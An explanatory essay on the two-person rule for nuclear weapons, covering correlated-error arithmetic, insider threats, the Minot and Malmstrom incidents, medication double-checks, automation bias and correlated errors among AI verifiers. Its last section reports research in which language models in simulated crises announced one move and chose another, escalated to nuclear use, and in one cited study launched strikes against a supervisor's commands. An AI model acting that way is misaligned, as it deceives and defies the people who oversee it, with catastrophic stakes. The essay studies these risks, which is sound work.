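The Department of Defense requires a human decision to arm a nuclear weapon, but allows a machine to disable one on its own. Modern warheads have two separate switches that must both operate before the weapon can detonate. One responds to the motion of flight, and an automatic sensor may operate it. The other needs a signal that represents human intent. The weapon may not store that signal, and a person must enter it. Some weapons also have a protection system that destroys vital parts when it senses tampering, without any human action.

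The person who enters the signal expresses someone else's intent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deep underground, missileers watch over America's nuclear weapons* quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying that missile crews receive no specific details about their targets when they launch. They know the number of a plan but not what it will hit, so they can't review the merits of a strike. The Air Force's rule that targeting data counts as valid on receipt applies to engineers, not crews, but it fits the way crews work.

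## How much a second verifier adds: the arithmetic and the record of human pairs

Launch crews can't judge whether a strike is justified, but two officers should still be less likely than one to accept a forged or garbled message. How much less likely depends mostly on whether they would make the same mistakes. No public figures exist for this, because the estimates of crew reliability that Hayes describes are classified and cover only valid orders. The error rates in the calculations below are therefore invented.

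### The arithmetic

Suppose each officer wrongly accepts an invalid order 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent, meaning that one officer's mistake doesn't change the chance of the other's, the chance that both accept is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the second officer makes false acceptance a hundred times rarer.

Now suppose that a tenth of each officer's errors share a cause, such as a misprint on a card that both of them read. Whenever that cause occurs, both accept the order, which happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time. The other nine-tenths of their errors are still independent, and these coincide (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081 of the time. The joint rate is the sum:

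0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 925.

This is more than ten times as high as 1 in 10,000, although each officer is as careful as before. If one officer wrongly accepts the order, the chance that the other will too is now almost 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Engineers often write the fraction of errors that are shared as β (beta). If each officer's error rate is p, the joint rate is βp + ((1 − β)p)². The first term covers shared errors and the second covers independent ones. As officers become more careful and p falls, the first term shrinks in proportion to p and the second in proportion to p squared, so shared errors soon dominate. When p is 1 in 100, the two terms are equal if only about 1 per cent of errors are shared. If a tenth are shared, shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the pair's failures. The pair's error rate then can never be less than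 a tenth of one officer's, however small p becomes.

If better training removed nine-tenths of the officers' separate errors but none of their shared ones, the joint rate would fall only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Removing just the shared errors would lower it to 0.00008. Giving two ordinary officers different sources of information may therefore do more good than finding two excellent officers who rely on the same source.

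The second officer also makes false refusals more common. Suppose each officer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of valid orders. An order goes through only if both accept it, which happens 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04 per cent of the time, so the pair blocks 3.96 per cent of valid orders, nearly twice as many as one officer would. If a tenth of refusals share a cause, some of them coincide, and the pair blocks slightly fewer, about 3.8 per cent.

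The table extends the example to three officers who must all agree. Each figure is the number of orders out of 10,000.

| Officers | Invalid orders accepted, errors independent | Invalid orders accepted, a tenth of errors common to all | Valid orders blocked, refusals independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.8 | 396 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 588 |

If a tenth of errors are shared by all the officers, adding a third officer stops less than one more invalid order per 10,000 but blocks 192 more valid orders per 10,000. This is a good argument for using only two, at least for honest mistakes.

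Voting can reduce the number of valid orders blocked. A Minuteman squadron needs votes from two of its five crews to launch. If each crew blocks 3.96 per cent of valid orders and the crews fail independently, the chance that four or more refuse and block the launch is about 1 in 84,000. Voting would help little against invalid orders. Although two crews would have to accept such an order, all five receive the same message, so their errors would largely coincide and false acceptance would stay close to 1 in 1,000.

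These rates apply only once an order has arrived. The risk in any year also depends on how often a crew receives an invalid order, which is presumably very rarely.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose calculating such risks for a whole nuclear command system, as regulators do for civil reactors. They would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. The fault could be software reporting a threat that doesn't exist. The chance of an accident is the chance that every safeguard fails. They suggest that states could agree on a limit, for example an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10 million a year.

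Each branch of an event tree must use the probability given that the earlier safeguards have already failed. In the example of the two officers, that is 11 per cent for the second officer. An analyst who used 1 per cent would underestimate the risk more than tenfold. Saltini and Pan accept that the method is weak at assessing human and organisational factors. This weakness is serious when the method is applied to the two-person rule, because the errors that two people share often come from their organisation.

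### An insider is not a random error

The calculations assume that wrong acceptances are accidental. An insider who wants an invalid order to go through will accept it every time, so only his partner can stop it. With the invented numbers, the chance that both accept an invalid order rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and it could be higher if the insider waits until his partner is tired, distracted or inclined to trust him. If the insider controls both checks, they provide no protection against him.

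*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes the same distinction between safety and security. Safety engineers protect against natural hazards and human error, while security planners face intelligent people who may think of a plan the designers missed.

Conspirators also don't pair up at random, because people who plan a crime look for help. If 1 officer in 1,000 were disloyal and commanders assigned partners by lot, both members of a pair would be disloyal only once in a million pairings. But Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes examined. The database covers crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites and excludes undiscovered crimes, so it can't give the exact rate among missile crews. It does suggest that multiplying two small probabilities would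 badly underestimate the danger.

Coercion can also defeat both members of a pair even if both are loyal. In 2004 thieves robbed a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. By the usual account, the thieves took both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together.

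A third person is more useful against conspiracy than against honest mistakes, because conspirators have to recruit or coerce one more person. Bunn says the forces guarding Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-man rule. He doesn't give the reason, but fear of collusion would explain it better than fear of error.

### Sagan's case against redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, who had earlier written about the always/never dilemma, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons:

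- Common causes: one failure can defeat several guards at once, and every new guard might be the insider.
- Shirking: each guard may take less care because he expects the others to catch what he misses.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

The murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 shows how the first can happen. After death threats that year, officials assigned extra security staff to her residence. Two of her guards conspired to kill her. One was a long-standing bodyguard and a favourite of hers, and the other had recently joined the detail.

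Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance but questioned how strongly. Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard working alone is 75 per cent effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, which falls to zero with six guards. Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the group's total effectiveness rises well above the peak in Sagan's model and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it soon reaches almost 100 per cent. No public data showed which model was closest to the truth.

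Even Sagan's pessimistic model favours a second guard. If, apart from the effect of shirking, the guards fail independently, one guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, two have 84 per cent and three have 83 per cent. Two guards who didn't shirk would have a 94 per cent chance, so shirking removes about half of the second guard's benefit, but two is still the best number.

Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can make each guard braver. Guards at some American power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A small force may also have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its critical tasks. He recommended measuring the effect of guard numbers in exercises where mock attackers try to break in.

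In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. Researchers can use a simulation to check whether an argument is coherent, but not to measure how much real guards shirk.

The main reply to Sagan is that the layers of protection around nuclear weapons have so far held, with no publicly known unauthorised launch or detonation since the two-person rule came in. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan himself as writing that the Cold War forces did better than "we should have reasonably expected", though worse than people knew at the time.

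This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of such a disaster had been 4.4 per cent in every year since 1960, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 2026 without one. The clean record makes a much higher risk implausible, but it isn't enough to tell whether the risk is 1 in 50 a year or 1 in 50,000. It is also little evidence about the two-person rule alone, because the weapons have coded locks and other protection. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) also requires every unit that stores or maintains nuclear weapons to be inspected at least every 24 months, unless it has a waiver.

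Researchers disagree about how far organisations can make up for human error. Some researchers who study "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, credit their good records partly to people backing each other up. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The two best-documented failures in the American nuclear force since 2000 give that view some support.

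### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without authorisation. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases, and this aircraft carried twelve, six under each wing. The crew thought the warheads had been removed, but the six missiles under one wing still had theirs.

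According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the procedures required four groups to establish what was in the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. The storage crew did not check properly, and the other three did not follow their procedures. If each group independently missed the warheads 1 time in 100, all four would miss them once in 100 million movements.

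The groups were not independent, because they all believed that the missiles were empty. Staff at Minot had decided to replace one rack on the original plan with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. The crews' daily work documents still listed the original rack, so nobody had removed the warheads from the replacement.

Major General Raaberg interviewed more than 70 witnesses for *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) and traced the mistake to the munitions squadron's scheduling meetings. Supervisors ignored the printed schedule and relied on informal slides prepared by a very junior airman. Someone changed the schedule without fully briefing the others. "They trusted each other, but never verified the information they received," Raaberg wrote. This is close to what Sagan meant by shirking, though the staff seem to have relaxed more out of trust than laziness.

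For the last check at Minot before the flight, an instructor radar navigator was supposed to examine every missile. He looked at only one, on the rack that carried no warheads. Raaberg concluded that a full inspection should have revealed the warheads on the other rack.

The Defense Science Board found that people at the bomber bases had been taking shortcuts for years:

- The storage crew's check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but the towing crew had started hooking up its trailer at the same time.
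- Staff had once marked racks of non-nuclear missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones. At Minot the marking had shrunk to a single sheet of paper.
- Each group had once compared serial numbers and signed a form when it took over the weapons. The Air Force had dropped this for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles.
- Some crew members did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

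The signed form probably did the most to keep the four checks independent, because it required each group to look for itself before accepting what the previous group had said. Without it, people could pass the same assumption through all four checks.

The towing crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the proper procedure. It had no better information than the crews at Minot, since the plan called for empty missiles. A verifier who shares everyone's false belief can apparently still catch the error if he carries out the inspection.

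The protection that did not depend on what anyone believed also worked. Raaberg found that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, though they could have dropped them in an emergency.

Nobody at Minot was trying to do something wrong alone, so it was not a simple failure of the two-person rule. The towing team, for instance, was supposed to have two members, but a second person can't notice a wrong act if both people think it is right.

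The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, led by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, examined the Minot incident and a mistaken shipment of missile parts to Taiwan. It reported that the investigations had revealed a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline. Inspectors had failed to notice the shortcuts before the Minot flight. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* describes a 2011 review in which the board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

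Teams can also fail on a much smaller scale. In May 2014 the chief of a three-person team working on a Minuteman missile from a Wyoming-based wing took a step that the technical instructions did not call for and caused about $1.8 million of damage. According to the Department of Defense, he was properly trained for the task. The Air Force decertified all three until they had retrained, which suggests that it held the other two partly responsible for not stopping him.

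### Malmstrom, 2014

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found test material on officers' phones while looking into suspected drug offences. They later found signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) gives the main findings. Investigators examined 88 cases and substantiated 79. Four officers were at the centre, and PBS reports that people called them "librarians" because they supplied answers to the others. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79:

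| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Malmstrom had roughly 200 missile officers, so about 40 per cent were implicated. If commanders had assigned crews at random, about 15 per cent of two-person crews would have had two implicated members, and more than 60 per cent would have had at least one. The true share with two could have been higher, because friends may have asked to serve together.

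The tests are part of the evidence that each officer knows his job. If many officers get their answers from the same four people, a wrong answer can spread to both members of a crew, and good test results won't reveal it. The two-person rule also depends on people reporting one another, but the five officers who only knew about the cheating kept quiet, as did everyone who took part. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said that if one person had spoken up, "this could have been very different". A separate criminal investigation uncovered the cheating.

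The officers cheated to score 100 per cent because their commanders used test scores to decide promotions. The pass mark was 90 per cent, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran the command in charge of the missiles, said that none of them needed the answers to pass, so the cheating doesn't show that the crews didn't know how to do their jobs. Wilson also said that it never endangered the weapons. Copying an exam answer is very different from accepting a false launch order, and there is no evidence that any officer accepted one.

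Wilson criticised commanders for trying to eliminate all human error, which he thought unrealistic for a mission "built around redundancy". He was right that crews have two members so that one can correct the other. But a partner is unlikely to catch an error he would make himself, and the officers at Malmstrom had been sharing test answers for two years.

The investigators were not sure how much the commanders knew. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that the investigators concluded no commander had known about the specific cheating, but that leaders had pressed young officers for high scores while tacitly condoning some rule-bending. Nine commanders and other senior officers lost their posts, and the wing commander resigned.

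Wilson said there was no sign of cheating at the other missile bases. Reporters at the briefing doubted this, with some reason. Investigators had interviewed groups at the other bases and asked every crew member to disclose anything disqualifying, but they had not searched phones, and phone searches were how they had found the cheating at Malmstrom.

The defence secretary also ordered wider reviews of the nuclear forces. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reports that Larry Welch, a retired general, helped lead the external review. Welch had also chaired the Defense Science Board's inquiry into Minot.

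### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have published far more evidence on paired checking than nuclear forces have. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares the answer, and the second usually confirms it.

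Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published the most informative study in 2021. Observers in an Australian children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Reviewers then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check of 3,296 of these and an independent check of only 36. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

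Where policy required a double check, the researchers found that the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower when nurses made one, but the difference was not significant, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Where a double check was optional and nurses chose to make one, the odds were 29 per cent lower. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it, although those who ask for a second check may also be more careful in general.

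The study shows that primed checks add little, but 36 cases are too few to show how well independent checks work. It also shows how rarely busy people check independently, even when policy requires a second person.

Other results are mixed. In a 1992 Australian hospital trial, Kruse and colleagues found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medicine and 2.12 when two did. That 29 per cent reduction is useful, but far less than the hundredfold improvement in the example of two independent officers. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks. All the nurses who double-checked noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of those who single-checked. Only 33 per cent of the double-checkers and 9 per cent of the single-checkers noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight,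 and with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors.

These findings apply only partly to launch crews. Comparing two codes is simpler than calculating a child's dose, so officers should make fewer errors. But nurses give real medicines every day and sometimes find real mistakes, while missile officers have only seen exercises and may come to expect every message to be valid. The hospital studies also didn't test a nurse who was trying to deceive her partner.

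The distinction between independent and primed checks probably applies to launch crews too. If the deputy at Delta One was looking at his own copy of the message when he repeated the commander's letters, he could have caught a misreading. If he was mainly listening to the commander, his check was closer to a primed one. The newer practice of giving each officer only half of the sequence makes it harder for one to just agree with the other.

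### Two-person crews and automation

A pair may do no better than one person when both rely on the same machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000). Students did a simulated flying task, alone or in crews of two, with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers counted omission errors, in which people missed an event because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they followed the aid even though other instruments contradicted it.

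Crews made omission and commission errors about as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced only the commission errors.

If a pair fails as often as one person, the second person is not adding a check. One possible explanation is that the two share nearly all their errors, so β in the earlier formula is close to 1. Another is that the crew members divided the instruments between them, so that only one was watching each.

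Students might not behave like trained crews, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) repeated the test with professional pilots in a flight simulator. Automation bias persisted in the two-person crews, and this time neither training nor a display prompt to verify the computer's information made a difference. After the computer falsely reported an engine fire, pilots in crews also remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. Asking two officers afterwards what they saw may therefore not reveal that they relied on the machine.

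These experiments were small and could have missed a real difference, and they used the cockpit technology of the 1990s. Pilots also have to keep flying while they deal with a warning, whereas a missile crew can give a message its full attention. The results apply most directly to tasks in which both people learn what is happening from a computer, such as watching for an attack, and less to comparing a message with a sealed card, as long as the officers read the card themselves.

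## How AI systems check, and how people behave beside them

How much an officer gains from a machine beside him depends on the kind of machine. Fixed logic follows instructions a programmer wrote, as when a device compares the code in a message with a stored one. A trained classifier has learned from examples to sort things into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from vast amounts of text and can answer almost any question in words. People loosely call all three AI, but engineers can establish far more about a code comparison than about a language model.

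### What engineers can prove and what they can only test

Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a person can, at least in principle, follow a conventional program from its input to its output. For something as small as a code comparison, engineers can also prove mathematically that the program gives the right answer for every input. Such a proof doesn't cover the chip the program runs on, and a bad chip caused the false alarm of June 1980. It also can't catch mistakes in the specification, because it shows only that the program does what the specification requires.

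Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, so having two adds less protection than if they failed independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote 48 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. The failures tended to overlap, and using a different agent, model or programming language didn't reliably prevent this. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes the same pattern in older studies of separately written programs and attributes it to shared specifications and difficult inputs.

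Even the 27 clean versions may contain faults. A program that fails 3 times in a million has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a million independent tests, so passing them all doesn't rule out that failure rate. To rule out a rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion tests without a failure. Being able to prove something about fixed logic is so valuable because testing for such low rates takes so many runs.

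Nobody can offer the same kind of proof for a trained classifier, because nobody can write down exactly what a missile looks like to a satellite. That is why engineers train the program on examples instead. The classifier stores what it has learned as a huge set of numbers, and Lin writes that people generally can't work out from them what rules it follows. Engineers can measure how often it errs on examples it wasn't trained on, but that error rate is only useful if real cases resemble the test examples.

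Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare checking an AI system with inspecting missiles. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can reveal a harmful AI output before it happens. Researchers are trying to understand what goes on inside AI systems, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

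Engineers can estimate a classifier's false alarm rate much better than the rate at which it would miss attacks, because there are no records of a real nuclear missile attack to test it on. Lin adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they can compare it with the truth. During a warning, they may not know the truth until the time the missiles are due to land.

The rarity of attacks also makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and that a real attack comes on 1 day in a million. In a million days it would raise, on average, about 100 false alarms and one true one. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would therefore be real, although the classifier would be right on 99.99 per cent of days. Officers would learn more from separate evidence about a particular alarm than from the classifier's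 overall accuracy.

An officer could ask a language model whether an order makes sense in the circumstances, as American submarine captains once had to ask themselves. Fixed logic and classifiers can't attempt this check. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that deciding whether the launch is a threat requires political and military context. A language model can at least take in news reports and diplomatic messages.

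But nobody can list every question such a model might face, and many have no agreed answer. Lin suggests that AI carries less risk in nuclear work where people have time to review its output, have clear criteria for evaluating it, and can isolate the system if it fails. A code comparison has a clear right answer, but deciding whether an attack is plausible takes judgement, and officers would be asking the model about it when they had the least time to review its output.

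### How often people follow bad advice

An officer working beside a machine can correct its mistakes only if he is willing to disagree with it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this willingness in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

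Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI seems to have made people most willing to follow its advice. These rates include people who moved from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice rather than how often people made errors.

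A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates good advice from bad. It repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. It counted only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the question, and only when the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

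The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These shares understate the danger, because the advice was right in many of the rounds. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training.

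The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected a correct answer in about 45 per cent of the counted rounds and, judging by the published counts, they probably rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. In a launch crew, the same behaviour would lead to false refusals.

The comparison has weaknesses. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. The researchers can't say whether military training explains the difference. Identifying aircraft is also unlike authenticating an order, and the experiment could not measure omission errors. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much harm deference does.

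Suppose that a machine and an officer each wrongly accept 1 invalid order in 100 when working alone, and that their errors are unrelated. Suppose also that the officer, after correctly rejecting an order, gives in to the machine 8.3 per cent of the time. The chance that both accept an invalid order is then:

0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.083) = 0.00092, or about 1 in 1,100

The chance of a false acceptance would be 1 in 10,000 if the officer never gave in, and about 1 in 530 if he gave in as often as the civilians did. Even if he gave in at the cadets' fairly low rate, adding him would make false acceptance about 11 times rarer instead of 100 times.

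Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, much as a nurse does in an independent check. An officer who saw the machine's answer first would be making a primed check, and might well do worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs lead people to verify an output themselves. Explanations from the machine can backfire, particularly with people who know little about AI.

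A very accurate machine can make its users less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for a machine that compares codes. It should be right nearly every time, so a missile officer might finish his tour without seeing it make a mistake. Commanders could include deliberate machine errors in exercises, though neither experiment tested whether that would help.

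The effect of time pressure is less clear. The usual theory is that people in a hurry rely more on the machine because they have less attention to spare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports that reliance rose under time pressure in some earlier experiments and fell in others. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured picture, so the result can't be attributed to time alone.

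Military accidents have happened both when crews trusted a machine and when they didn't. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people on their own side in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to faulty automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation found only that the system had recorded accurate data about the flight and that the crew misread it.

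Armed forces already rely on AI advice when time is short. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven, a system that helps identify targets, needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had over two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. There seem to be no public figures on how often officers accepted a wrong recommendation. With so few people handling so many targets, each recommendation probably gets less human attention than before.

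### Whether different models make different mistakes

An officer may not catch a machine's mistake, but another machine might. This would work best if the two machines made mistakes on different cases, and researchers have recently measured how much language models' mistakes overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

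Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models became more alike as they became more capable. A government that picked the two best models available might therefore get a pair that makes unusually similar errors.

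Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. A verifier that approves another program's output could fail the same way.

If verifiers can only accept or refuse, two models that err on the same case give the same wrong answer, so it matters how often their errors coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine models that labelled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The researchers calculate that the nine models provided as much evidence as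 2.18 independent ones.

If two models each wrongly accept an invalid order with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is φ (phi), the chance that both accept it is p² + φp(1 − p). The table below assumes that p is 1 in 100. Its three middle rows use the lowest, average and highest correlations between pairs of the nine models.

| Correlation between errors | Both accept an invalid order | Share of the first model's errors that the second catches |
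|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.16 | 1 in 590 | 83% |
| 0.39 | 1 in 252 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 1 in 165 | 39% |
| 1 (identical) | 1 in 100 | 0% |

A typical second model would catch 60 per cent of the first one's errors, which is useful but far below the 99 per cent that an independent check would catch. The table is only a guide, because the nine models were wrong much more often than 1 time in 100, and correlations measured on common mistakes may not hold for rare ones.

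Using two different models instead of two near-copies of one helps a little, but different models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged which of two answers was better provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. The average error correlation between different models was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

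The correlations can be higher when models have to judge an uncertain situation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three competing companies, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research on other questions, so the gap is approximate. The companies have also released newer models since then. Nobody seems to have published such a figure for pairs of launch officers, whose errors may be closely correlated too.

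Different models also fail together when they receive the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* argues that models from different makers should count as one source if they rely on the same sensor data, database or software tool. Debate between them doesn't help if they all start from the same faulty evidence.

Lin writes that an AI program combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the training tape of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack would. Someone had to look beyond that data to recognise the error. A second or third model reading the same data would presumably have agreed with the first. But Lin's conclusion depends on the tape being the program's only source. A simple program with its own connection to the radars might have been a better check than an advanced one that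 received only the tape's data.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most public evidence on how language models handle nuclear decisions comes from games in which they play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each player led a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

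At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a much larger attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

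GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that testers need to try a model with and without time limits before they call it safe. He acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would lead to nuclear use. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Some instructions encouraged players to act, such as the warning to a leader that "this opportunity may not come again". No humans played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in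 a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The games are even weaker evidence of how well a model would verify an order. A leader in Payne's simulation decides what to do, while a launch officer checks whether an order is genuine. No model in the games had to authenticate a message, notice a forgery or refuse to consent to someone else's order. How readily a model escalates as a leader may not predict how accurately it would compare two codes or whether it would catch a forgery.

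Some of the results bear on the assessment of an attack. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent saw the move without knowing it was unintended. The models sometimes recognised a danger and still forecast restraint. In one game Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 launched the strike that turn. The models' announcements were also a poor guide to their behaviour. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini only half the time, so testers can't learn how a model will act just by asking it.

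*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. But whether a model will stay within its instructions is more relevant to a verifier. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 models and found that models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. These simulations are closer to the launch officer's position than Payne's games are, because someone else had the authority to decide.

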